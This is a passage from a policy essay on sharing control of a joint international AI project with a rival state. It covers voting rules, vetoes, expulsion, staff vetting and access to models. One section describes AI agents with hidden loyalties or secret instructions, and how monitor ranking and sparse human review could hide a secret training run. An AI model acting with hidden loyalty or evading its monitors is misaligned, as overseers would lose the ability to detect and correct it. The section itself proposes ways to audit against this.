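Even so, the voting rules did not prevent a united West from outvoting the Soviet Union. The United States and its treaty allies held about 73% of the initial shares. Twelve of them were among the 18 largest investors, which would have given them a bare majority on the 22-seat council. But no single state could pass or block a decision, because even a member at the voting cap held less than a third of the votes. The Soviet Union was willing to join a body in which the Western allies could outvote it together, as long as the United States could not do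 so alone.

### Other reasons to join

Designers of AI projects can't be sure that better voting rules changed Moscow's mind, because several other things also differed between 1964 and 1979.

One was détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s. Governments negotiated the treaty soon after the Helsinki accords and the joint Apollo–Soyuz space flight of 1975. Détente may well explain why Moscow took part in the talks, but it explains less well why Moscow stayed. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, yet some years later Downing still described the Soviet Union as Inmarsat's second most active member.

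Shipping is probably a better explanation. The Soviet Union had few international telephone calls but one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and those ships needed reliable communications and a way to call for help. The fleet also earned Moscow votes, because shares depended on use after the initial period, and the operating agreement credited half of each link to the country under whose authority the ship sailed. Intelsat and Inmarsat both rewarded heavy users, but only Inmarsat provided something the Soviet Union used heavily. Moscow also hoped to sell launches to Inmarsat. In 1983 it offered to launch a satellite for about $24 million, when its American and French competitors were asking $28 million and $30 million.

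The Soviet Union also had little at stake. If it had lost every vote, its ships would have had worse or more expensive communications, but no decision of the council could have weakened its armed forces much, because it had its own satellites and the treaty left national security systems alone. Votes in an AI project, however, might determine which country had the strongest economy and army, so a rival would want far more protection before it accepted a minority share.

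China joined Intelsat in 1977 even though the United States could still cast up to 40% of the votes. China wanted the service and had no comparable satellite network to protect. The Soviet case suggests that fairer votes help to bring in a great power with its own programme, but it cannot show how much, because the Soviet Union had a shipping interest and was offered better votes at the same time.

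### Forethought's shares

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought closely follows the first Intelsat agreement. The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Other members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies would get no votes.

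Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill acknowledges this and argues that it makes the project more acceptable to Washington and faster to run. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of developer, the limits on the values built into the model, the timing of deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty.

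The founders together would have 67% of the vote, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so they could pass any such decision even if a rival held the remaining 33% and voted against it. The same majority could amend the treaty, including any clause China had negotiated for its own protection.

China could not reach 33%. It has about 17% of the world's population, so its part of the reserved equity would be roughly 0.9%. If it also bought everything on sale, it would have about 24%. To block a major decision, it would need about 9.5 more percentage points. Even if every other country outside the founding group sided with it, they would add only 9.1, so it would still have to win over at least one founder. In that extreme case a single defection would usually be enough, because the average ally would hold just under 1.9%.

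In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), the same threshold as for unlocking the weights. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement and mentions only vote shares. China gains nothing directly in either version because it would not be a founder.

The proposal also does not specify what happens to the votes attached to equity that companies buy. They might disappear, which would increase every state's share of the remaining votes, as the table shows.

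| Equity held by companies | United States | All nine founders | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

Once companies held 22% of the equity, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, it could amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement.

Alternatively, the project could keep requiring two-thirds of all equity, so that each company share worked like an abstention. If companies held the full 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and opponents with more than 10.33% could block a major decision. The countries in good standing, with 10%, would fall just short on their own but could block a decision if an average ally joined them. Because the treaty lacks a sentence specifying which equity counts, private investment could either free the United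 States from its partners or make it more dependent on them.

It is unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes, since many of those countries would not be members. The board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment, so even India and China would need to buy equity to get a seat.

### The same project under Inmarsat's rules

Suppose China bought the whole 23% and the council had 22 seats: one for each founder, one for China and 12 for the other states holding the reserved 10%. Inmarsat's cap would cut the American vote from 52% to 25%. The 27 percentage points removed could be split equally among the other 21 council members, or the United States could offer them for sale and its allies could buy them all.

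| | Forethought's rules | Cap, excess divided equally | Cap, excess bought by allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Eight allies | 15% | 25.3% | 42% |
| China | 23% | 24.3% | 23% |
| Twelve other states | 10% | 25.4% | 10% |
| Could the founders pass a major decision alone? | Yes | No | No, they have only 9 of 22 seats |

If the project divided the excess equally, the founders would have about half the votes and would need eight of the 12 other states to reach two-thirds. China could block a decision with the support of five of them. Neither great power could act without persuading countries outside its own camp.

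If the allies bought the excess, the founders would still have 67% of the votes, so the cap would achieve nothing by itself. The double majority would provide some protection because the founders would need three more seats, though three small states may not be hard to win over. Designers who copied the cap without the headcount requirement would be leaving out the more useful rule.

Inmarsat's rules would reduce the United States' voting power much more here than they did in 1979, when its initial share was 17%, below the 25% cap. In MacAskill's project, that cap would take away more than half of its votes, and it could no longer settle ordinary business alone. Intelsat's milder 40% cap would take 12 percentage points from the United States and leave the founders with at least 55% of the votes. They could pass major decisions without other members' votes only if the allies received almost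 all of those 12 points.

### Vetoes and deadlock

A rival could ask for a veto instead of more votes. The treaty could provide one by raising the voting threshold. If decisions required 80% of the votes, as the United States proposed for amendments in 1969, China could block them with 23%. The treaty could also name the states whose consent is necessary, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council.

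MacAskill's plan already gives the United States a veto, since all the other members together would hold only 48% of the votes and could pass nothing without it. China would be asking for the same power over major decisions.

What a veto protects depends on what happens when a vote fails.

| Decision | What happens if it fails | Effect of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Change the voting rules | The old rules stay | A rival keeps what it negotiated |
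| Release a model | The model stays unreleased | One state can delay the benefits for all |
| Pause a risky training run | Training continues | One state can make all the others bear the risk |
| Pass a budget | The money runs out | One state can starve the project |
| Punish a cheat | The cheat goes free | The cheat can protect itself |

A veto is easiest to justify for changes to the voting rules, because a rival needs certainty there and delay does little harm. The case for a veto over pauses is very weak, because the project might have to stop a dangerous run within hours. It would be safer to let a large minority order a short pause and to require wider agreement to resume. A lagging member could abuse this power, as it could a shutdown switch, so the pause would have to expire unless more members supported it.

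Voting rules for punishment are harder to set. A great power will not readily join a body that can condemn it by majority vote, and the Soviet Union raised this objection, among others, to the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946. But if the accused member can veto the verdict, the others can only respond outside the organisation.

Simpler rules can deal with routine deadlock. The treaty could let last year's budget continue until the members agree on a new one. Intelsat's 60-day rule let a minority delay a contract or a launch but not block it. Intersputnik avoided deadlock altogether by letting members opt out, but this works only when members can go separate ways. A state that objects to the release of a powerful model would still be affected by others' use of it.

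A veto also binds only the organisation, so members can still act outside it. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without authorisation from the Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed it. If China blocked every new training run, the United States could do the work in its own companies' data centres, and the project would survive in name only. A rival with a veto therefore has some reason to use it sparingly, at least while the leading state can do the work elsewhere.

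MacAskill sees the risk of stalemate in the Security Council as a drawback of a project run by the United Nations. He also accepts that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. The choice between them depends largely on whether a slow project that includes China would be safer than a fast one that China is trying to beat.

### Expulsion

A state with a large voting share can still lose it if the other members can expel the state. The 1964 agreement let Intelsat's committee treat a member as having withdrawn if it had not paid what it owed. Inmarsat's treaty went further, and a state could lose its membership for breaking any obligation. Before expelling a state, the assembly had to wait at least a year after written notice, hear the state's case, and find that the breach had happened and was impairing the organisation's work.

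Each state had one vote in the assembly, and expulsion needed two-thirds of those voting. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria were five of the 28 states that had joined when the treaty took effect. If all 28 voted, ten votes could block an expulsion, so even with the other four on its side, the Soviet Union would have needed five more. An arbitration tribunal could not have stopped an expulsion, because under the treaty no ruling between the parties can prevent the assembly from ending a membership.

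MacAskill's draft lists the exclusion of would-be members as a major decision but has no procedure for removing existing members. The founders could use their 67% of the vote to add one by amendment.

CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2023, its council confirmed that it would let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their formal link with the laboratory. Despite Ukrainian objections, CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow.

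ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, kept Russia as a full member. Russia continued to supply parts, including a large ring-shaped magnet that reached the site in early 2023.

Russia's legal position explains much of why CERN ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine while ITER did not. Russia had never been a CERN member state and had no vote in the council. Its agreement ran for five years at a time, so the members only had to decline to renew it. At ITER, Russia was one of seven members, with China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. ITER's founding agreement allows members to withdraw but has no procedure for expelling them. China and India would also have been unlikely to support expulsion, whereas nearly all of CERN's members were European states that had condemned the invasion.

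ITER also needed Russia's magnets. Its members contribute mostly components, and replacing a Russian magnet would have delayed the project by years. This protection weakens once the parts arrive, since a member has little leverage from a magnet already in France.

The protection from expulsion that a member gains by contributing might weaken faster in an AI project than in other international projects. If Chinese researchers had improved the training method, or Chinese institutions had supplied data, the other members could expel China and still benefit from those contributions through the trained model's weights. China would have more lasting protection if it steadily supplied something physical, such as electrical equipment or refined rare earths, or if it hosted some of the project's data centres.

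A prudent rival would seek full membership with no expiry date, narrow grounds for expulsion and a say over any change to them. It would also want the treaty to state what it would receive if it left. Inmarsat paid a departing member its share of the organisation's net assets. China would want a working copy of the latest model, and would be wise to have that copy before any dispute began.

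## Staff, nationality and security clearances

Council members can vote only on what they know about, and a rival state's best source of information about the project's daily work is its own nationals on the staff. If researchers at the project secretly trained a second model for Washington, a Chinese engineer in the same building might notice within weeks, while the Chinese delegate might go on approving budgets for years. But the leading state would also suspect these employees first if someone stole the model weights.

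### Two views of leaks

Goldstein and Salib want knowledge to spread between the two sides of their joint laboratory, which would hire the best researchers from both countries and let them exchange ideas freely. Silicon Valley engineers already do this at house parties, which annoys competing companies. But Goldstein and Salib write that "leaks are a feature" between rival states that both need to keep up.

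Mixed teams would make it less risky for China to close its own programme. If the laboratory broke up, Chinese engineers who had helped to train its last model could start on the next one at home. Washington would see this as giving away a lead of about seven months.

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, calls for very strong information security so that states outside the project cannot steal the model weights and use them to build more advanced systems unsafely. His draft treaty counts a model as secure only if nobody can steal it "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". He chose the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries, partly because they already share secrets. He lists weaker security among the disadvantages of involving more countries. Much of his argument is about safety. A project with a monopoly can pause for a few months at a dangerous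 point, but a theft could end the monopoly.

MacAskill proposes inviting China to join but does not say whether Chinese nationals could work on the models. The contractor, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, would presumably decide this under American rules.

The choice between these views depends mostly on who receives the weights. If China gets only limited access, any Chinese engineer on the project could leak the rest, whereas giving China a full copy of every model would leave its engineers little to steal.

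The benefit and the danger are closely linked, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the project has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 are Chinese, and a secret side project needs 20 people. If managers picked those 20 at random, the chance of including at least one Chinese employee would be about 88%. If each Chinese employee also has a 1% chance of passing secrets home in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Cutting the Chinese staff to 20 lowers the yearly risk of a leak to 18%, but it also leaves only a 33% chance that a Chinese employee is on the side project's team and could notice what it is doing.

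Managers with something to hide would staff a team with 20 trusted Americans rather than choose its members at random. A rival should therefore care at least as much about who assigns people to teams as about how many of its nationals the project employs.

American politicians want fewer Chinese nationals to have access to advanced technology. In January 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), senators called for an end to Chinese scientists' access to US national laboratories, which had approved as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years. In April, senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and how they vetted staff with privileged access (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier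 models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

A ban would also deprive the project of talent. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that American AI companies are vulnerable to insiders. But she also said that Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that theft alone does not explain their progress.

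### Who vets the staff

The United Nations has faced this problem since it began. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff. In 1945, the governments setting up the organisation considered a proposal to let each state approve the hiring of its own nationals. Most of them rejected it because it would have let governments put political pressure on the Secretary-General, according to *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture Dag Hammarskjöld gave at Oxford in 1961 while he was Secretary-General.

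The United States nevertheless introduced something close to it. In 1952, a grand jury and a Senate subcommittee were looking for communists among the Americans at UN headquarters in New York. Hammarskjöld recalled that the charges concerned few people and rested largely on inference. On 9 January 1953, President Truman signed an order, National Archives' *Executive Order 10422* (1953), that set up loyalty checks for American staff and applicants. In its amended form, it works as follows:

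1. The Secretary-General sends the names to the State Department.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI and other agencies.
3. If they find anything damaging, the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A loyalty board offers the person a hearing, though it may rely on evidence that it keeps secret from them.
5. The board advises the Secretary-General whether there is "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government.

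The Secretary-General could ignore the government's advice. Hammarskjöld said the organisation had insisted on this freedom because a Secretary-General who dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence the government would not show him, would in effect be taking instructions from that government. But an employer is unlikely to hire someone whose own government has called them disloyal, and applicants knew this.

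One of them, the public health expert David Ozonoff, eventually won in court. He had passed an FBI investigation in 1970 for a six-month job at the World Health Organization and would have needed another clearance to return. In 1984, a federal appeals court held that the order violated the First Amendment as applied to WHO applicants, because it penalised political advocacy. *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (Breyer, 1984) notes that WHO apparently had no such arrangement with any other country. The court also weighed the government's security needs and found them too slight to save the order. It might well decide differently about jobs at a laboratory with the most powerful AI in the world.

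American security checks on American staff would worry a rival, because they select for loyalty to one member of the project. American checks on the rival's own staff would worry it more. If the United States hosted the project, it could cite secret intelligence to refuse a visa to any Chinese engineer skilled enough to recognise a hidden training run. China would lose a good observer and have no way to check the reason.

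If the sending state chose the staff, China would get people it trusted, but Washington would assume that some of them were intelligence officers. There is precedent for this. In August 1986, the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN staff, as he bought secret documents from an informant. The sending state also risks having its own officials recruited by a rival. Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official at the UN, spied for the CIA before he defected in 1978.

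Vetting its own staff would be the most neutral arrangement, but the project could not do it without help from governments. Hammarskjöld admitted that the UN could not have an investigating agency like those of governments and had to accept their help. An AI project would have more money, but Chinese police would be very unlikely to let its investigators question an applicant's neighbours in Chengdu.

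The UN's compromise, in which governments supply information and the organisation decides, is probably the best available model. An AI project could also let any member object to a candidate, but only within a fixed time and with evidence that a mixed panel can read. A government could still withhold records that would clear a candidate, or invent records that would count against them. The rule would also have to bind contractors. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American defence and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of cooperation.

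### Khrushchev and the three secretaries

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev doubted that any vetting could produce an impartial official. He told the journalist Walter Lippmann in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men", a remark Hammarskjöld quoted at Oxford.

Khrushchev had come to this view, or at least begun to press it, over the Congo crisis. UN troops went to the Congo in July 1960 at the request of Patrice Lumumba's government. The government then split, and Moscow accused Hammarskjöld of helping the West to remove Lumumba. That September, Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, a plan diplomats called the troika.

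Khrushchev explained his reasoning privately to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, in a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960). He said the United States would never tolerate a Secretary-General who served socialist interests, so Moscow should not have to tolerate one who served American interests. He argued that a disarmament treaty would need an international force, and that if Secretary-General Hammarskjöld commanded it, the United States would in effect command it. Khrushchev said his complaint was about the system, and that he would not have objected to Hammarskjöld as the Western member of the proposed three-person executive.

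Nasser replied that a Secretary-General's conduct depends on the powers that states give him and on the people who carry out his orders. Egyptian soldiers in the Congo had refused to shoot when the UN command ordered them to seize an airfield. A rival's nationals can therefore obstruct an operation the rival opposes, as well as observe it, if they hold jobs the operation requires.

The troika failed because it gave each bloc a veto over daily work. TIME's *Russia* reports that few neutral states supported it, since they expected the veto to paralyse the UN. The Soviet Union made the same demand in talks on a nuclear test ban, where its negotiator said, "We are never again going to be caught with a neutral". After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, Moscow accepted a single successor. According to TIME, it still wanted to require him to consult three assistants on every issue,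 while the United States would accept five assistants whom he had no duty to consult.

An AI project could take something from both offers. Each great power would name a deputy director who could read any file and attend any meeting but not block a decision. China would see what the directorate was doing, and the project could still act quickly.

Hammarskjöld told reporters soon after the lecture that there might be no neutral man, but that a person of integrity could still take "neutral action". Neutral action is a better standard for a suspicious state, because the state can check what an official did more easily than what the official believes. This standard works only if someone keeps a record of what officials do and the rival state can read it.

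### Quotas, merit and secondment

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring and requires "due regard" to wide geographical recruitment. Inmarsat, which the Soviet Union joined, also hired on merit. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), Inmarsat's Director General appointed the staff, but its council had to approve the most senior officials, and more than a third of the members could block the appointment of a Director General by objecting within 60 days.

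Intelsat took the same position when it courted Moscow in the 1980s. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an extract from a 1989 Senate committee print, describes a visit by Intelsat's leaders to the Soviet Union in March 1985. The United States worried that membership would give Moscow Western technology. Intelsat's deputy head answered that the Soviet Union would have no quota of staff posts and no automatic access to the organisation's activities. It could invest, earn a return and cast one vote in the assembly. Moscow signed a memorandum on its rights as a customer later that year, but had still not joined by 1989. Nothing in the account suggests that staff posts were the reason, and Moscow had long objected to Intelsat's weighted voting.

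Those terms may be good enough for an investor in satellites, since a country can tell whether its telephone calls get through, but it cannot tell from outside whether an AI laboratory is training a second model. China would therefore have a strong case for reserved posts, though a plain quota is easy to abuse. The leading state could give the posts to translators and accountants, or China could fill them with officials trained in espionage who know little about AI. Guaranteeing China a minimum share of each technical team, with competitive hiring for the individual posts, would be harder for either side to manipulate.

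The length of contracts can also affect independence, because a seconded official works for the organisation for a year or two and then returns to a government job. The planners of 1945 doubted that people who depended on their governments for their future could fully put the international interest first. Hammarskjöld accepted some secondment but warned of "serious strains" if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff.

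A sending state can keep close control over the staff it seconds. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official seconded to the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract expire despite good reports on his work, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error in the outcome.

A rival, though, learns more from an official with divided loyalties. A permanent employee who fully obeyed Article 100 would make the project more neutral, but could not report to Beijing on what he had seen. The project could give the two jobs to different people, with permanent staff running it and a smaller group of openly national observers watching them and reporting home.

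### The inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible from 1991 for ridding Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, it depended on arms and intelligence experts lent and paid by member states.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. The United States gave the commission's leaders the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same services to guard the weapons and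 the regime.

A more damaging story followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the *Washington Post* report, which was based on American officials. According to the report, American technicians installed a system in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. The interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The White House declined to comment directly, while the Secretary-General and both men who had led the commission denied any knowledge of it.

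UNSCOM collapsed only partly because of spying. Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998, and the inspectors had left before the December air strikes. But reports of U.S. spying made it much harder to send them back. According to *Arms Control Today*, the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility, and Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials worried about other UN disarmament work.

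The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999 through *UN Resolution 1284*, which made the new inspectors international civil servants under Article 100, recruited from the "broadest possible geographical base". National intelligence agencies could give the new body information but could expect none in return. The change did not win over the doubters at once. The resolution passed with 11 votes in favour, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999), and the new inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002.

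Putting more nationalities in senior posts would probably not have exposed the hidden antennas, since the commission's Swedish and Australian leaders had missed them. Finding them would have required a technician with permission to open the equipment. A rival joining an AI project should therefore ask for jobs in maintenance and network operations as well as research.

### Rooms, and rules for going home

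US export rules make it difficult for staff of different nationalities to share even an office. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a Chinese engineer in Texas might need a licence to look at a colleague's screen.

The project could set separate access rules for each kind of material, because the material a rival most needs to see is not always the most worth stealing.

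| Material | What a rival could learn from it | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little, just by reading them | The whole model |
| Training code | How the project builds its models | A short cut to similar models |
| Safety test results | What a model can do | Some of its weaknesses |
| Records of chip use | Whether unexplained work is running | Very little |
| Maintenance records | Who has opened or changed the machines | Some help with a break-in |

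Every great power should have access to chip and maintenance records, which reveal a lot about cheating but little about how to build a model. No one should be able to access the model's weights alone. The project could require an American and a Chinese engineer to both be present, much as nuclear forces require two people for sensitive tasks. Training code is the hardest case because a rival needs to read it to understand what the project is building, but a good engineer who reads it can remember the main ideas without copying a file.

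The leading state could most easily abuse its position by declaring a room closed for national security and moving the most important work there. A treaty could forbid rooms open to only one nationality and give every member the entry logs, but it could not stop American staff from discussing methods privately outside work.

Engineers also take what they know when they leave. A project could bar them from frontier work elsewhere for a time. If a training method lost half its value every six months, a one-year ban would leave only a quarter of it. But the United States would find it almost impossible to check that an engineer who had returned to Beijing was obeying the ban, and China would have the same trouble with an American who moved to a company outside the project.

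Such a ban must not cover reports of cheating. A rival may have only months to respond to a betrayal, so a returning employee should be free to describe a suspected breach on the first day home, even if the technical details have to wait. The treaty would also need to guarantee staff the right to leave. Otherwise a host could detain a witness on a charge of espionage, or a sending state could keep its staff obedient by holding their passports.

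### When AI agents do the work

These rules assume that people do most of the work, which is becoming less true. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and acted entirely alone in none of the work that Anthropic measured. To get these figures, Anthropic had Claude models rate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Сизов's *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company simultaneously.

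AI agents make a secret side project easier to staff. If they let three people do the work of the 20 in the earlier example, the chance that a randomly chosen team includes a Chinese employee falls from 88% to 27%. With enough agents, one person might be able to do the work alone.

An AI agent has no nationality, but someone writes its instructions, chooses which files and tools it can use, and decides which of its actions a human must check. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) warns that a model inside a government agency can pose the same kind of risk as a disloyal employee, and that existing insider policies do not cover it. The paper is mainly about models that depart from their developers' intentions, but a rival would also worry about agents that follow secret instructions from the leading state or have a hidden loyalty to it.

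Anthropic's own oversight shows how little of what agents do reaches human reviewers. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers see roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000. A Chinese reviewer on that team would see only what the system ranked highest, so whoever set the ranking could keep a side project out of sight without hiding any files.

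A rival such as China should therefore ask for the AI agents' instructions and permissions, the complete logs and the monitors' settings. It could draw its own random sample of transcripts. If one transcript in every 1,000 came from a side project, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising it would be harder, because the instructions might look like ordinary research. It could also run its own AI over all the logs, which would probably catch more.

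The logs are worth stealing too, since they contain code, failed experiments and the reasoning behind successful ones. One solution is to run the rival's monitoring model on machines inside the project and let only short alerts leave the building, after a mixed team has checked that they contain no technical secrets. The leading state could use that check to block a real alert, so the rival's observers would need the right to report that an alert had been blocked.

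The project could also give every member a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. Any later change to the logs would alter the fingerprint, so members could detect it. But this would not reveal agents that no one had logged. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the logged work with the chips' total running time and ask what the unlogged hours were for.

Anthropic may soon provide a partial test of such access. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. But Anthropic is inviting them by choice, whereas a rival that had given up its own programme would want a right of access that the project could not withdraw during a dispute.

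## Access to the models, and whether the models favour one state

A rival state that had votes, on-site engineers and access to the logs would still want to use the project's models. Proposals differ in what they offer, from a share of the profits to a copy of the model. A government that depended on the model would also want to know whether it worked as well for Beijing as for Washington.

### Five things a state could receive

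The simplest thing to give a state is money, through equity that pays it part of the profits whether or not it can use the model. With paid use, the state sends requests over the internet to the provider's machines, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Guaranteed capacity adds a right to a fixed amount of running time, so that other customers cannot use up the capacity the state needs. A private copy of the weights lets the state run the model on its own machines. The training method is the code, data and know-how it would need to make the next model itself.

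The table assumes that the project's machines stand outside the recipient's territory.

| What the state receives | Who can cut it off | How fast | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of the profits | The project, or a government that freezes the account | By the next payment | Money already paid |
| Paid use | The provider or its government | Hours | Past answers |
| Guaranteed capacity | The host state | Minutes to hours | Past answers |
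| A private copy of the weights | Nobody, but the supplier can withhold the next version | At the next release | A working model that ages |
| The training method | Nobody, once the state's engineers know it | – | The ability to train models, given enough chips |

Paid use also exposes the customer, because the provider's machines have to read each request to answer it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that relied on such a service would always have a month of its questions stored in another country. The provider could also switch the ministry to a slightly weaker model, which would be hard to notice from the answers alone.

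Customers can sometimes distil a model they have access to, by sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. A joint project that sold access to China would have to decide whether China could train other models on the replies.

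A private copy is of little use to a state without chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had the graphics chips that AI uses. China could run a copy, but a 2025 estimate in the same paper gives it about 15% of the total performance of the world's large AI clusters, compared with about 75% for the United States. With identical weights, the United States could therefore have run about five times as many copies as China.

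### Forethought's terms for good standing

A country outside Forethought's proposed project would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably trained no model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not attacked member countries, including through cyberattacks. In return, it would receive part of the profits, cheap but restricted API access, and the right to trade in products that AI develops. The project would also promise it a fair share of newly valuable resources and pledge not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

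The money would matter far more to small countries than to China. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion in profit a year and about 190 countries qualified. Tonga would receive around $260 million, roughly half its current GDP. China would receive about 0.9% of the total, or $9 billion, which is about 0.05% of its GDP.

Only members could buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as the Nvidia H100 or better. A non-member in good standing would therefore depend on the API, because it couldn't buy the hardware to build a replacement. It could use only the models the project chose to open to outsiders, so it would have no right to use the best one.

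The clause about attacks would also worry Beijing. Washington has repeatedly accused China of hacking American networks, and the founders have enough votes to decide whether China loses its standing over an accusation. The United States would face no such consequence for hacking Chinese networks, because the test applies only to countries outside the project.

Inmarsat, the maritime satellite organisation that the Soviet Union joined, had a simpler rule. Article 7 of its convention, in the United Nations treaty series, opened the satellites to ships of all nations, including non-members, and forbade the council to discriminate by nationality when setting the conditions of use.

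An AI project could copy the clause by promising every customer the same price, speed and version of the model, whatever their nationality. This would at least make open discrimination a breach. The council could still adopt a condition that looked neutral but affected one country, such as a ban on customers whose governments run large AI programmes. Breaches could also be harder to detect, because a customer may not know which version of a model has answered, whereas a captain could tell whether a call had gone through.

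### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran once owned part of Eurodif, a French-based company set up to enrich uranium for power stations, but never received any fuel from it. The company was founded in 1973 with several European partners. One of them, Sweden, withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% share through a joint holding company with France. The Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant at Tricastin in southern France, and about $180 million more in 1977. The loans entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output.

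After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its money back. When it later revived the programme and asked for the uranium, France refused. The dispute lasted until December 1991, when the two countries settled. France repaid about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its indirect stake but got no enriched uranium.

Iran had broken off the contract itself, so Eurodif is a less clear example of betrayal than Iranian officials have claimed. They have nevertheless cited it for decades as the reason Iran must enrich uranium at home. A joint AI project could provoke the same reaction if it paid a rival state its dividends but denied it access to the model. China would then have a grievance, as well as enough money to build a replacement.

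Iran's share in Eurodif did eventually protect its investment, though the refund took more than a decade. A lender can survive that delay, but a state that had closed its AI laboratories could fall far behind in a tenth of the time.

### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose supplier fails to deliver. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million for it, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the money. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host the reserve in 2015. By December 2019 French and Kazakh suppliers had delivered 90 tonnes, enough to run one large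 reactor for about three years.

The release rules are short. A country can buy from the reserve if:

- its supply has been disrupted and it cannot obtain fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and its board is not considering any problem with the country's safeguards;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, under which the IAEA inspects all its peaceful nuclear activity.

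The buyer pays the market price in advance. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies, without a vote of the member states. This is a better way to decide eligibility than in Forethought's project, where the founders would vote on whether a country is in good standing.

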